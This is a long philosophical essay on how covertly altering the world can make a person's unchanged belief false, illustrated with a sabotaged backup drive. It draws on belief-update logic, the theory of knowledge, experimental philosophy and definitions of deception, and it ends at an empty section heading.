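# Making a person's unchanged beliefs obsolete by quietly altering the world they describe

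## How an unchanged belief becomes false

A stale belief is one that was true when a person formed it but is now false because the world changed and the belief did not. Most stale beliefs arise without anyone intending them, as when a shop moves or a road floods and some people have not heard. Sometimes, though, a person causes one through a covert change, which is a change to the world made so that people relying on the old state do not learn of it. This person does not need to lie or argue anyone out of a belief.

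Philosophers and lawyers ask whether quietly altering the world to make someone's belief false is deception or manipulation. Psychologists measure how often people notice changes, and engineers and nuclear inspectors design seals and logs that reveal hidden ones. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out rules for how a reasoner should update beliefs about a changing world, and these rules show most precisely how an unchanged belief becomes false.

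### The backup drive

On 1 March Ines tests her backup drive by restoring her files from it. They all come back intact, so she correctly concludes that the drive works. The drive sits in a cupboard at her office, and every night a program copies her files to it over the network and then sends her the message "backup succeeded". On 10 March an adversary disables the drive. On 1 June her main disk fails, and she finds that there is no backup to restore. The detection delay (the time between a change and its discovery by the person who relies on the old state) is 83 days.

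The story has three versions, which differ in what the adversary is after.

- **By-product case.** He steals the drive to sell it. He makes sure that nobody sees him, but Ines's opinion of her backups is of no use to him. If she had found the cupboard empty on 11 March he would still have had his money.
- **Reliance case.** He leaves the drive in the cupboard and ruins it, because he means to lock the files on her main disk and demand a ransom (the failure of 1 June is then his own work). This plan needs her to go on trusting the drive. If she knew, she would buy another one the same afternoon and his threat would be worth nothing.
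- **Cover-up case.** He has the same plan, and he also forges the nightly message. In the by-product and reliance cases the messages stop on 10 March and Ines, who gets a great deal of automatic mail, fails to notice. Here they keep coming.

Ines holds the same belief throughout, and on 1 June she is equally without a backup in each version.

### The persistence assumption

Ines tested the drive once and trusted it for three months. She was relying on the persistence assumption, the default that a thing stays as it was last found until there is a sign of change. Nobody can do without this assumption, even for a few seconds. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Pollock imagines someone standing between two clock towers who wants to know whether the clocks agree. She reads 2:45 on one, turns round, and reads 2:45 on the other. She never saw both at once, so her answer depends on assuming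 that the first clock did not jump while her back was turned. On Pollock's account, perception samples bits of the world at different times, and a person can put the samples together only by assuming that the world is stable.

Pollock argues that we cannot first learn from experience that things mostly stay as they are. To learn that chairs keep their shape and place, a person must look at a chair twice and recognise it as the same one. She recognises it largely by its shape and place, so she must already assume that these have not changed. If the chair and the desk swapped all their visible properties while she was out of the room, she would mistake each for the other. Experience can still refine the assumption, for example by showing her that milk goes off faster than honey.

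Researchers in artificial intelligence ran into the same default when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic. Most actions leave most things unchanged, and stating this case by case takes almost M times N statements for M actions and N properties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would require nearly 100,000 statements just to record what doesn't change. The researchers looked for a general rule, the "common sense law of inertia", that would let them assume an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

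The default need not be equally strong for ever. In Pollock, in *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, the strength of the presumption falls as the last observation recedes. Let ρ be the probability that a property which holds at one moment still holds one step later. Then the probability that it holds after Δt steps is

½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½.

Pollock sets ρ at 0.999 in his reasoning program OSCAR, a value he calls arbitrary. If one step is a day, Ines's drive has a probability of 0.991 of working on 10 March and 0.916 on 1 June. The formula levels off at one half because it suits a property that is as likely to return as to disappear. A dead drive doesn't recover, so ρ^Δt would suit it better. That gives nearly the same result on 1 June, 0.912, but after ten years the two formulas give 0.50 and 0.03. With either formula, if Ines lets her confidence in the drive decay at a sensible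 rate, she still puts the odds that it works at about ten to one on 1 June, when she needs it.

A defeater, Pollock's word for information that removes the support for a conclusion, should have stopped Ines. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, as a failed test restore would. An undercutting defeater weakens the inference but leaves open whether the conclusion is true, as when Ines reads that drives of her model tend to fail within weeks. A covert adversary tries to keep her from encountering either kind.

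### Update and revision

When news arrives, what a person should believe depends on whether the news is about a change in the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), separate two operations that earlier work had treated as one. Belief update adjusts beliefs because the world has changed, while belief revision corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same. Recording an employee's raise in a database is an update, because the old salary was correct until the raise.

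The two can give different answers from the same beliefs and the same news. Give Ines two drives, A and B, and let her know only that exactly one of them works. She has two possibilities in mind:

1. A works and B is dead.
2. A is dead and B works.

Now she learns that A is dead. If nothing has happened to the drives in the meantime, this is revision. She crosses out possibility 1 and concludes that B works. But suppose she learns that somebody dropped A down the stairs this morning, and that it is dead now whatever it was before. This is update, and she has to work out how the accident changes each possibility. In possibility 1, both drives are now dead. Possibility 2 stays as it was, since A was dead already. She ends up believing that A is dead and not knowing whether B works.

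Ines starts from (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b), where a means "A works" and b means "B works", and then learns ¬a. Revision gives ¬a ∧ b, while update gives only ¬a. If she mistakes sabotage for a correction, she will confidently put her files on drive B without good reason to believe it works.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's general recipe for update works in the same way. It moves from each world the person considers possible to the nearest world in which the news is true, and collects the results. "Nearest" means the least change, and every world is nearer to itself than to any other. They also give eight postulates, U1 to U8, which an operator satisfies exactly when it follows this recipe. U2, the one that matters for Ines, amounts to a persistence assumption stated in logic: if the news already follows from what a person believes, her beliefs stay as they were.

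An update therefore needs a trigger. In Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, a person makes an observation, looks for the most plausible event that would have caused it, and then works out what else that event would have changed. Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* treats update as a special case of working out the results of an action without feedback, which also presupposes that the reasoner has been told of some action, and Ines has not been told of any.

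### When the input never comes

On 1 March Ines's beliefs include "the drive works". On 2 March she observes nothing about the drive. In the formal treatment, this means she receives a trivially true sentence. Such a sentence follows from any beliefs, so U2 requires her to leave hers unchanged. The same happens every day through 10 March, when the drive dies and her belief becomes false. She has obeyed the rule on each of those days, and she obeys it again on 11 March.

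Friedman and Halpern prove in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that if a person's beliefs are correct and her observation gives *sufficient information* about a change, her beliefs are still correct after the change. Information is sufficient when no world that fits it is nearer to the old world than the new world is. An empty observation is never sufficient if anything has changed, because the old world also fits it, and no other world is as near to the old world as the old world itself. The theorem guarantees that Ines's beliefs stay correct only while she gets sufficient information, which the adversary denies her by keeping the changes secret.

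So the false belief does not show that she reasoned badly. Friedman and Halpern say much the same of an innocent example, in which a woman parks her car outside her house with a full tank, goes indoors, and comes out later to find the car where she left it. Even if somebody took it for a drive in between, they hold, the most reasonable thing for her to believe is that it was there all along. (Whether Ines could be said to *know* that her drive worked, even while it did, is a further question.)

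The car example is part of a broader finding. Friedman and Halpern reported in *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use, and their longer paper makes those assumptions explicit. Revision shares some of them. To guarantee that a reasoner accepts what she observes, Friedman and Halpern make the simplest assumption, that observations are always true. They also have to assume that an observation carries no information beyond its own content. A trekker in Nepal who sees that it is raining in Boston also learns something about television in Nepal, which neither revision nor update can represent.

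Other assumptions are specific to update. The new beliefs depend only on the present beliefs, not on how the person came by them. Anything abnormal is also assumed to have happened as late as possible. The owner of the car finds it in its place, then notices that the tank is no longer full. If her husband also has the keys, the obvious guess is that he took the car out while she was indoors. But that would put the abnormal event earlier than necessary, so under the update rule she must conclude that the fuel inexplicably disappeared in the last few moments.

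Ines finally learns of the damage when the restore fails on 1 June, but the rule dates it to just before then. She would therefore ask who had been in the office on 31 May, a mistake that helps an adversary who struck on 10 March. Friedman and Halpern conclude that update is sure to be safe only where there is always enough information to characterise the change. They find this plausible for databases, but less so for an agent reasoning about action in the world.

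That finding counts against one rule, and better ones are possible. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) argues that update and revision are each too restrictive and that everyday belief change mixes them. A mixed rule could let Ines correct in June what she believed about March. But no rule of this kind helps her on 11 March, because she still has no new information for it to use.

In the by-product and reliance cases, Ines stopped getting the nightly messages, and a more alert person would have treated the silence as news. Boutilier gives an example of this kind, in which a warehouse agent is expecting a truck that does not come. The agent explains the absence by snow on the road and predicts that other trucks on the same route will be late too. Ines could likewise have explained the missing message by a dead drive, a crashed program or an overzealous spam filter, and gone to look. So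 she wasn't quite beyond criticism in those two cases. She followed the update rule perfectly, but the rule as it stands doesn't count a missing message as an observation.

This also explains why the adversary in the cover-up case forges messages. Under Katsuno and Mendelzon's rule, the forged message has no effect, since Ines already believes that the drive works and U2 leaves her belief unchanged. The forgery is useful against an alert reasoner, who would otherwise notice that no message had come. It also undoes the decay in Pollock's formula, because each night's message counts as a fresh observation. On 1 June her evidence appears to be one day old instead of 92, and if she takes the message at face value, the probability that the drive works rises from 0.916 back to 0.999. The assumption that observations are true has failed, and she cannot discover this by applying the rules more carefully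 to the observations she has.

### The marble in the basket

For decades, developmental psychologists have studied when children understand that other people can be wrong by showing them a character whose belief becomes false when something changes out of sight. In the best-known version of this false-belief task, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. While Sally is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble is. From about the age of four or five, most children point to the basket, where Sally left it.

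Sally is in the same position as Ines, except that she misses the change because she is away, whereas Ines misses it because the adversary hides it. Sally's belief was true when she formed it, nobody told her anything false, and she has good reason to look in the basket. The task doesn't specify Anne's motive. Anne may want the marble, or she may want to see Sally look in the wrong place, but Sally's belief is the same either way.

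The children who pass saw the move, so they know both the old state and the new one and can easily tell that Sally's belief is stale. To Sally, it seems like any other belief she holds. She can grant that some of her beliefs have probably gone stale since she last checked, but she cannot tell that this is one of them by examining the belief itself, only by looking in the box.

### One belief or many

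Saying that the *same* belief was true on 1 March and false on 10 March raises a puzzle. Ines believes "the drive works", in the present tense, and philosophers disagree about what a present-tense sentence contributes to a belief.

On one view, the content of a belief can change its truth value, so Ines has one belief throughout and the adversary makes it false. On the other view, a complete content includes its date. "The drive works on 1 March" is true and stays true whatever anyone does to the drive afterwards. "The drive works on 10 March" is a different content and, if it means the whole day, was never true. Ines then accepts a series of dated contents rather than keeping one belief, and those she accepts from 10 March on are false. Pollock builds his theory on dated contents. In his theory, seeing that something is so gives a reason to believe that it is so at that time, and concluding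 that it is still so later is a separate step that relies on the persistence assumption.

Friedman and Halpern show that much of the difference between update and revision is a choice of language. They take a system that describes a changing world with undated sentences, such as "the block is on the table", and replace each sentence with a set of dated ones. Both versions describe the same process, but the dated sentences never change their truth value, so after translation a system built for update is very nearly one built for revision. It still lacks a complete ranking of the possibilities by plausibility, but several variants of revision don't require one.

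Either description, then, explains how Ines came to be without her files. The phrase "unchanged belief" fits the first more naturally. On the second, dated description, it means an unchanged habit of accepting the next dated content in the series. The choice between them matters more for blame. On the dated view, the adversary has arranged the world so that Ines will form new false beliefs day after day, which sounds somewhat closer to deceiving her than making an existing belief false.

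## What the person loses

When the adversary disables the drive on 10 March, Ines's belief that it works stops being true. Philosophers also ask whether a belief is justified, meaning roughly that the person has good enough reasons to hold it, and whether it amounts to knowledge. Knowledge requires truth, so Ines can't know that the disabled drive works. But a justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 with examples of people whose well-founded beliefs are true only by luck. Suppose that on 20 March the adversary puts a working drive with all her files on it in the cupboard. Ines is right again that she has a backup, but she is relying on a test of a different drive, and most philosophers would say that she doesn't know she has one.

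On 9 March, Ines's belief seems to be true and justified, and to count as knowledge. By 11 March it is false, so it is no longer knowledge. It is harder to say whether it is still justified.

### Whether she is still justified

Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on how things look to the person who holds it. How things looked to Ines did not change on 10 March, so in their view, if her belief was justified on the 9th, it is still justified on the 11th. To support this, they imagine someone whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, yet she seems as reasonable as anyone else.

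Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Trusting a drive for ten days after a full test is such a process if we count everyone who does it, but not if we count only the people a saboteur has picked out. Reliabilism by itself doesn't settle which group to count.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the stricter view that a belief that falls short of knowledge breaks the rule for believing, and that the demon's victim has an excuse but no justification. On this view, Ines has only an excuse from 10 March on. The intuition that she is still justified may be less reliable than it feels, because people are bad at telling excuses from justifications. In *An Open and Shut Case* (2015), Turri describes a tendency he calls excuse validation. When researchers present someone who has definitely but blamelessly broken a rule, roughly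 half of people deny that she broke it. The strict and lenient views can still agree that Ines had not reasoned badly by 11 March.

By 1 June, how well justified Ines's belief is depends on the version of the story. Many philosophers think that evidence a person ought to have noticed can weaken her justification even if she overlooked it. On that view, the missing messages have weakened Ines's justification in the by-product and reliance cases, while the forged messages in the cover-up case have kept it strong. She is therefore best justified in the cover-up case, where the adversary has deceived her most thoroughly.

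Alspector-Kelly's encyclopedia entry *Epistemic Closure* distinguishes the *basis* of a belief from its *warrant*. The basis is whatever prompts the belief. The warrant also includes everything else, in the person's mind and surroundings, that must be in place for her to know on that basis. On 11 March Ines still has her basis, the successful test, but she has lost her warrant, because it depended partly on what was in the cupboard, and that has changed.

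### The parked car

Even on 9 March, Ines's knowledge was less secure than it looks. *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (Vogel, 1990) describes a driver who parked a few hours ago on a side street in a major city and clearly remembers where. Most of us would say the driver knows where the car is. But thieves steal hundreds of cars in American cities every day, and many people feel that the driver doesn't know that nobody has stolen this one.

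These answers conflict. If the car is still on Avenue A, nobody has stolen it and driven it away, and the driver can see that this follows. According to the closure principle, anyone who knows one thing and believes a second because it follows from the first also knows the second. So either the driver knows that nobody has stolen the car, or the driver doesn't know where it is, or the principle is false.

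The driver seems to know that the car is on Avenue A but not that nobody has stolen it. Probability can't explain the difference, because the second claim is true whenever the first is, and so is at least as likely. Vogel compares the driver to someone with a lottery ticket, who doesn't know that it will lose however long the odds are. A win would be unlikely but not abnormal, and because the ticket is just like all the others, it would be arbitrary to conclude that this one will lose without concluding the same about the rest. Once somebody mentions theft, the driver starts to think of the car in the same way, as one of many that might be stolen.

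Ines's belief has the same structure. "The drive works" entails "nobody has disabled it". On 9 March she would assert the first without hesitation, but if someone asked about the second, she might admit she hadn't checked. A covert adversary makes this second claim false.

Vogel wanted to defend closure, which Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick had rejected. Nozick's theory of knowledge explains why the driver gives different answers about where the car is and whether it has been stolen. On his theory, you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false, a condition philosophers call *sensitivity*. Suppose the driver could easily have parked on the next street instead. If the car were not on Avenue A, that would probably be why, and the driver would remember it. So the belief about where the car is meets the condition. But if a thief had taken the car, the driver would still believe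 that nobody had, so the belief about theft fails it.

Ines does worse than this driver. If a drive that worked on 1 March were dead on the 9th, something would most likely have happened to it in between, and she would still have trusted it. So by the sensitivity condition, she doesn't even know on 9 March that the drive works, regardless of the adversary. The condition seems too strict. Alspector-Kelly repeats Vogel's example of someone who leaves a glass of iced lemonade on a patio for four hours in 95-degree heat. This person surely knows that the ice has melted, but would still believe it had melted if somebody had secretly put the glass in the fridge. Nobody did, and if the mere possibility of such a covert change were enough to destroy knowledge, we would know very little about anything out of sight.

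The most popular alternative is *safety*. A belief is safe if it is true in every situation that could easily have come about and in which the person holds it. Defenders of safety hope to keep closure. They say that if no thief would want the car, the driver knows where it is and also knows that nobody has stolen it. If a thief wants that model, the driver knows neither, even though the car hasn't moved.

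On this view, the adversary may have destroyed Ines's knowledge before he touched the drive, because what she knew depends on when he could get to it. Suppose he had a key from the beginning of March and could have gone in on any evening. He could easily have acted on the 8th, which would have made Ines's belief false on the 9th. Her belief on the 9th was therefore unsafe, so although it was true, it was not knowledge. If he could get a key only on the 10th, her belief on the 9th was safe from him.

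Some readers will accept that, since many philosophers already accept something like it. They think a traveller who looks at the one real barn in a district full of barn façades doesn't know that it is a barn. But Alspector-Kelly gives a reason to doubt that a lack of safety explains why we hesitate to attribute knowledge in these cases. Suppose one of the balls a lottery player needs is firmly stuck in the wire of the cage. She could no longer easily win, so her belief that she will lose is now safe. Yet she has no idea about the ball, and she still doesn't seem to know that she will lose, apparently because her evidence is only statistical. Ines's evidence about saboteurs on 9 March is statistical too, whether or not one is planning a visit. If this diagnosis is right, she didn't know that nobody had disabled her drive, and she wouldn't have known it however safe her office was.

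Contextualists instead take the pattern as evidence that the word "knows" does not always stand for the same relation, as Nagel explains in *The Psychological Basis of the Harman-Vogel Paradox* (2011). On this view, "Ines knows that the drive works" may be true in a chat about holiday photographs and false in a meeting about security, with no change in Ines.

Di Bello (2014), in *Epistemic closure, assumptions and topics of inquiry*, argues that closure applies within an inquiry but doesn't extend to the assumptions that every inquiry makes. The driver knows where the car is, assuming that nobody has stolen it. An example of Alspector-Kelly's supports the same distinction. A couple read on a posted timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While his wife is buying coffee, the husband asks an agent whether the timetable has changed, and learns that it hasn't. He would say that his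 wife knows when the train leaves, but not that she knows the timetable hasn't changed, since only he checked.

Di Bello's description seems the most useful for Ines's case. On 9 March she knows that the drive works, assuming that nobody has interfered with it. The adversary attacks that assumption, which she isn't investigating. People may disagree about what she knows on the 9th, but by the 11th the drive is dead, so she doesn't know that it works.

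### What people say about the car

For decades philosophers on both sides assumed that closure is part of how ordinary people think about knowledge. Turri tested this in five experiments on American participants recruited online. In the main story, Mr. Maxwell parks at work in space C8 on half of his days and in D8 on the others. Today he parked in C8. At lunchtime his assistant asks whether the car is in C8, and adds that car theft is not unheard of. Maxwell looks carefully out of the window in the *perception* version, and thinks carefully for a moment in the *inference* version. Either way he replies that the car is in C8 and has not been stolen, and he is right about where he parked.

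The fifth experiment used a story closer to Ines's. Mrs. Palmer sets her computer to analyse data and walks across the hall. Her assistant mentions that hackers sometimes crash computers. Mrs. Palmer either looks through the window into her office or thinks for a moment, and then says that the computer is running and hackers have not crashed it.

The table gives the percentage of participants who credited Maxwell or Palmer with each piece of knowledge.

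| Experiment | Participants | Inference: knows the car is there, or the computer is running | Inference: knows there has been no theft or hack | Perception: knows the car is there, or the computer is running | Perception: knows there has been no theft or hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 92 | 42 | 88 | 95 |
| 2 | 123 | 81 | 36 | 95 | 80 |
| 4 | 153 | 86 | 36 | 92 | 86 |
| 5 | 160 | 81 | 50 | 87 | 92 |

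In the first and fifth experiments each participant judged only one of the knowledge claims, and in the second and fourth everyone judged both. In the third, Turri gave 80 participants all the possible combinations of the two judgments and asked which best described Maxwell. One was that he knows where his car is but doesn't know that nobody has stolen it, a combination philosophers had called "abominable". In the inference version 25 of 40 participants chose it, compared with 3 of 40 in the perception version.

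Some participants may have doubted that Maxwell had made the connection between theft and an empty parking space. In the fourth experiment, Turri therefore had Maxwell draw the conclusion aloud and asked participants whether he knew that a stolen car would not be in C8. Only 40 percent said he did, which is low for something so obvious, but the gap persisted among them. In the inference version, 61 percent of these participants said Maxwell knew where the car was, and 23 percent said he knew there had been no theft. Turri concludes that ordinary thinking does not include an unrestricted closure principle, though it may include one for beliefs based on perception.

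The main critics are Beebe and Monaghan, in *Epistemic Closure in Folk Epistemology*. They replicated the basic result with 120 people and a seven-point agreement scale. In the inference version, participants agreed that Maxwell knew where his car was (average 6.20) and were neutral on whether he knew there had been no theft (3.75). Beebe and Monaghan accept the pattern but think it reflects a mistake in applying the concept of knowledge. They also point out that "inference" is an odd name for what Maxwell does. He remembers where he parked and assumes the car is still there, so the results may be about memory. Ines also has only her memory to rely on.

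To find out whether the pattern is a mistake, Beebe and Monaghan gave the stories to 254 undergraduates and 208 professional mathematicians, who are practised at deduction. In the inference version of the car story, the undergraduates' average rating was 5.70 for whether Maxwell knew where his car was and 3.52 for whether he knew it had not been stolen. The mathematicians' averages were 4.13 and 2.46. The mathematicians violated closure less often, mostly because they were less willing to say that Maxwell knew where his car was. Beebe and Monaghan think the mathematicians were right and that ordinary participants credit Maxwell with too much knowledge.

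Turri was not convinced. Replying to an earlier draft by Beebe and Monaghan, he pointed out that even the mathematicians were more willing to say that someone knew where the car was than that they knew there had been no theft. This is surprising if training removes the error. Beebe answered that the evidence did not yet settle the matter.

Both sides find that people are reluctant to say that someone like Ines, who has not looked, knows that nobody has interfered. They disagree only about whether "she knows that it works" should be withdrawn as well. Other stories by Beebe and Monaghan suggest that people do withdraw it when the threat is hard to rule out. In one, wizards destroy cars and leave exact replicas. Participants who read that Maxwell had only thought about it gave near-neutral ratings for his knowing where his car was (4.58) and for his knowing that it wasn't a replica (4.50).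 Turri and his colleague Wesley Buckwalter objected that wizards might simply confuse people, so Beebe and Monaghan tried realistic stories, about a white table under red light and a leopard behind a jaguar's sign. Again, most answers respected closure. Beebe and Monaghan suggest that when a possibility is hard to rule out, people are less willing to grant knowledge in general, though they say that this needs more research. If they are right, someone who heard about a saboteur skilled at forging messages would be less inclined to say that Ines knew even on 9 March.

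### "If it had changed, I would have heard"

Ines might defend her belief by saying that she would have heard if anything had happened to the drive. People often reason this way. Someone who hasn't seen the news since yesterday, for example, is still confident that the prime minister is alive. Sanford Goldberg, in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011), argues that when we reason like this we depend on other people for our beliefs, much as we do when we accept what they tell us, and that this can be reasonable.

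Inferring from a lack of news that nothing has changed is reasonable only under certain conditions. There must be a source that would report a change and is good at discovering such things and passing them on. Enough time must have passed for someone to discover the change and report it. The person must also be in a position where a report would reach her, and she must not have received one.

The death of a prime minister meets these conditions within hours, but the loss of Ines's drive hardly meets them at all. In the by-product case, a colleague might open the cupboard, find it empty and say something, so her colleagues' silence is weak evidence that the drive is still there. In the reliance case, the ruined drive looks fine to anyone who opens the cupboard, so their silence is no evidence that it still works. The backup program is a better source, but it reports successful backups, so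 its silence is a sign that something is wrong. Ines instead finds its silence reassuring, as she would with a smoke alarm.

In the cover-up case the adversary controls the source, which gives Ines a second stale belief. On 1 March she believed, correctly, that she would get a sign if the drive failed. She still believes this, but it has been false since 10 March. Goldberg's conditions mostly concern the world around the person, so an adversary can break them by altering that world, just as he broke the drive.

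Hearing nothing is stronger evidence that a belief still holds when a change would probably have been reported. Ordinary breakdowns are often likely to be reported, and increasingly so as the weeks go by. A report of a covert change stays unlikely because the adversary chose a method that nobody would report. Ines can therefore reasonably expect that she would have heard about worn-out bearings, but she has almost no reason to expect that she would have heard about something the adversary changed.

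### Whether he touched her mind

Some philosophers of mind would dispute that the adversary left Ines herself unchanged, although everything so far is consistent with that view. He altered a drive, and because her belief was about that drive, it was no longer true and she no longer had knowledge.

Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowing is a state of mind in its own right, as believing and wanting are. If so, and if Ines still knew on the morning of 10 March that the drive worked, the adversary changed her state of mind that day from knowing to merely believing, without changing anything inside her head. Nagel (2011) observes in *Knowledge as a mental state* that psychologists who study how we attribute mental states also count knowledge as one, while philosophers' standard examples are beliefs, desires, intentions and experiences such as pain.

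The usual objection is that knowing combines a belief, which is in the mind, with things outside it, such as the drive in the cupboard actually working. The adversary changed only the drive. Similarly, Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died in prison, but the hemlock did nothing to her body. Ines also behaves on 11 March just as she did on the 9th, which would be strange if her mind had changed in any way that matters. Williamson replies that knowledge explains conduct over longer periods. A burglar who knows that there is a diamond in the house will search all night, while one who believes it only because somebody told him, falsely, that it is under the bed may give up after looking there. This is a good point, but nothing Ines does differs in this way for 83 days.

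On Williamson's view, any event that makes false something a person knew also changes the person, whether or not anybody intended or hid it. When a shop moves, it alters the minds of all the customers who knew the old address and haven't heard. If knowledge also requires safety, the adversary altered Ines's mind as soon as he wanted the drive and had a key. This view gives little support to the claim that he intruded on her mind, because a flood would have altered it in the same way.

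In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some written records can hold a person's beliefs just as memory does. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street. In their view, he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook. The notebook counts as part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically.

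An adversary could send Otto to the wrong street in two ways. He could move the museum and leave the notebook alone, so that Otto's belief would become outdated, just as Ines's did. Or he could change "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's handwriting, which on Clark and Chalmers's view would be tampering with Otto's memory itself. They tentatively suggest that Otto must also have endorsed the entry at some time in the past. If that is necessary, the forger has erased Otto's old belief, but Otto gains the new one only when he reads the page. Clark and Chalmers also remark that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally in the way that interfering with the person does.

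Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a reliable connection to a mind does not make a thing part of it. Otto has to read his notebook with his eyes, and a forged page misleads him just as a forged street sign would. On their account, the forger has changed Otto's evidence, not his memory. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Ines's drive is not part of her mind, because she goes months without consulting it. The forged messages aren't either, because she receives them as new information. A note on her phone with the date of her last test might be part of her mind if she carried the phone everywhere and trusted the note without question.

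The last challenge comes from externalism about content, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers hold a different liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water. When people there say "water", he argued, they mean that liquid. Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), considered a person who moves between two such places without noticing. At first her thoughts are still about the water at home, so she is wrong when she looks at a foreign lake and thinks "that is water". After she has spent years drinking the local liquid and talking to the local people, her thoughts come to be about that liquid, and the same words express a truth. Philosophers call this gradual change slow switching.

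Suppose an online service keeps the word "backup" in its menus but quietly stops storing separate copies, so that deleting a file on a customer's computer also deletes it from the service. The next day, a customer's belief that her files have a backup is out of date. If other services do the same and she lives with the new arrangement for ten years, she may come to mean by "backup" what everyone around her now means by it. Her belief would then be true again, even though the company had restored nothing and she had noticed no change in her own mind.

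Paul Boghossian raises the main difficulty in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989). People seem to know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings, but this customer could not tell by reflection which of the two beliefs she has. Burge answers that when she thinks "I believe that I have a backup", the word "backup" takes its meaning from the same surroundings in her belief and in her report of it, so she can't misreport her present belief. But when she looks back on what she believed ten years ago, she will describe it with the new concept and get it wrong, although she has forgotten nothing. Other philosophers doubt that exposure alone would replace the old meaning, and think she would end up with a mixture of old and new.

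If slow switching does occur, a change to the world counts as a change to the person only when it is a lasting replacement of one kind of thing by another under the same name, and she deals with the replacement for a long time. Sabotaging a drive in a cupboard doesn't meet these conditions. On 1 June Ines's thoughts are still about the drive she tested on 1 March, which is why they are false.

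## Whether it counts as deception

Ines's belief about her drive is false because of what the adversary did. Whether he deceived her depends on how deception is defined, which philosophers dispute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon sets out seven definitions, most of them attempts to fix a fault in an earlier one.

Mahon treats lying separately. On the traditional definition, a person lies if he makes a statement to someone else that he believes to be false, intending her to believe it. The adversary doesn't lie in the by-product and reliance cases, because he makes no statement. He does lie in the cover-up case, when he sends "backup succeeded". The message seems to come from a program, but people can lie through machines, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine.

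Deception doesn't require a statement. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag in plain view so that the thief thinks he is going away. But an attempt to deceive counts as deception only if it succeeds, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

### Two ways to cause a false belief

Under the traditional definition, to deceive is to "intentionally cause to have a false belief" that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The word "intentionally" excludes honest mistakes and tricks of the light that make a white object look red.

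The phrase "cause someone to have a false belief" is ambiguous. It can mean getting a person to believe something false, or making false something they already believe. Similarly, a man can make his neighbour the owner of a worthless painting by selling her a forgery or by ruining a good painting she already owns.

If deceiving someone means causing her to hold the false belief, the adversary has not deceived her about the drive in any version. Her own test on 1 March convinced her that it worked, and she would have believed the same if he had done nothing. If making her belief false is enough, the answer depends on his intent. In the reliance and cover-up cases, he wants her to be wrong because his ransom depends on it. In the by-product case, he may foresee that someone will be wrong about her backups, but that isn't his aim.

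The first reading is almost certainly the intended one. Mahon's examples are of people who cause others to believe things, and the next definition on his list, from the philosopher Thomas Carson, unambiguously requires the deceiver to cause someone "to believe p", where p is false. The second reading is also too broad. Suppose a woman finds that a colleague has copied her password, and she quietly changes it. She intentionally makes his belief about her password false, but few people would say that she has deceived him.

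It makes little difference here whether beliefs have dates built into their contents. If they do, Ines acquires a new false belief every day from 10 March, which sounds closer to deception. But the adversary only makes each of these beliefs false. She would have formed them without him, because she habitually assumes that the drive still works.

Carson's definition also doesn't require the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. If Michael persuades Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. This would matter if the adversary had poured water on the drive and left without finding out whether it still worked. It doesn't change the verdict on any of the three versions, because the adversary still hasn't brought Ines to believe that the drive works.

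In the cover-up case, he does give her a new, false belief. The forged message she reads on 11 March leads her to believe, as he intended, that the program copied her files the night before. So even under the narrowest definition, he has deceived her about each night's copy. It is less clear whether he has also deceived her about the drive.

### Making a false belief last

Carson offers another definition, which also covers causing someone to *persist* in a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who published an influential classification of deception in 1977, test for this by asking whether the person would have lost the belief or given it up if not for what the deceiver did.

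The cover-up case fails the test, even though it looks like an obvious instance of deception. Without the forgeries, the messages would have stopped on 10 March, as they do in the reliance case, where Ines doesn't notice. So she would have kept her belief without the forgeries. Mahon mentions a weaker test, which requires only that the person would otherwise have had a greater chance of losing the belief. The forgeries pass it easily, since every missing message would have given Ines another opportunity to notice. The weaker test also seems better, because whether a forger is deceptive shouldn't depend on how carefully his victim reads her mail.

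In the reliance case, whether he caused Ines to keep believing that the drive worked depends on what we compare his act with. If he had left the drive alone, she would have had the same belief, and it would have been true. If he had smashed it and scattered the pieces on the office floor, she would have found out. His quietness therefore sustains her belief only in comparison with noisy sabotage. But "but for the act" most naturally means no sabotage at all, and on that reading he hasn't caused her to keep a belief she would otherwise have lost.

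Suppose he cracks the casing while ruining the drive, then glues it so that she won't see the damage. Without the glue she might have found out, so by gluing the casing he causes her to keep her belief. A more skilful saboteur who never cracks the casing doesn't cause this. On this account, only the clumsy man is a deceiver, which is strange because both men had the same plan and left the drive looking the same.

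### Bringing about evidence

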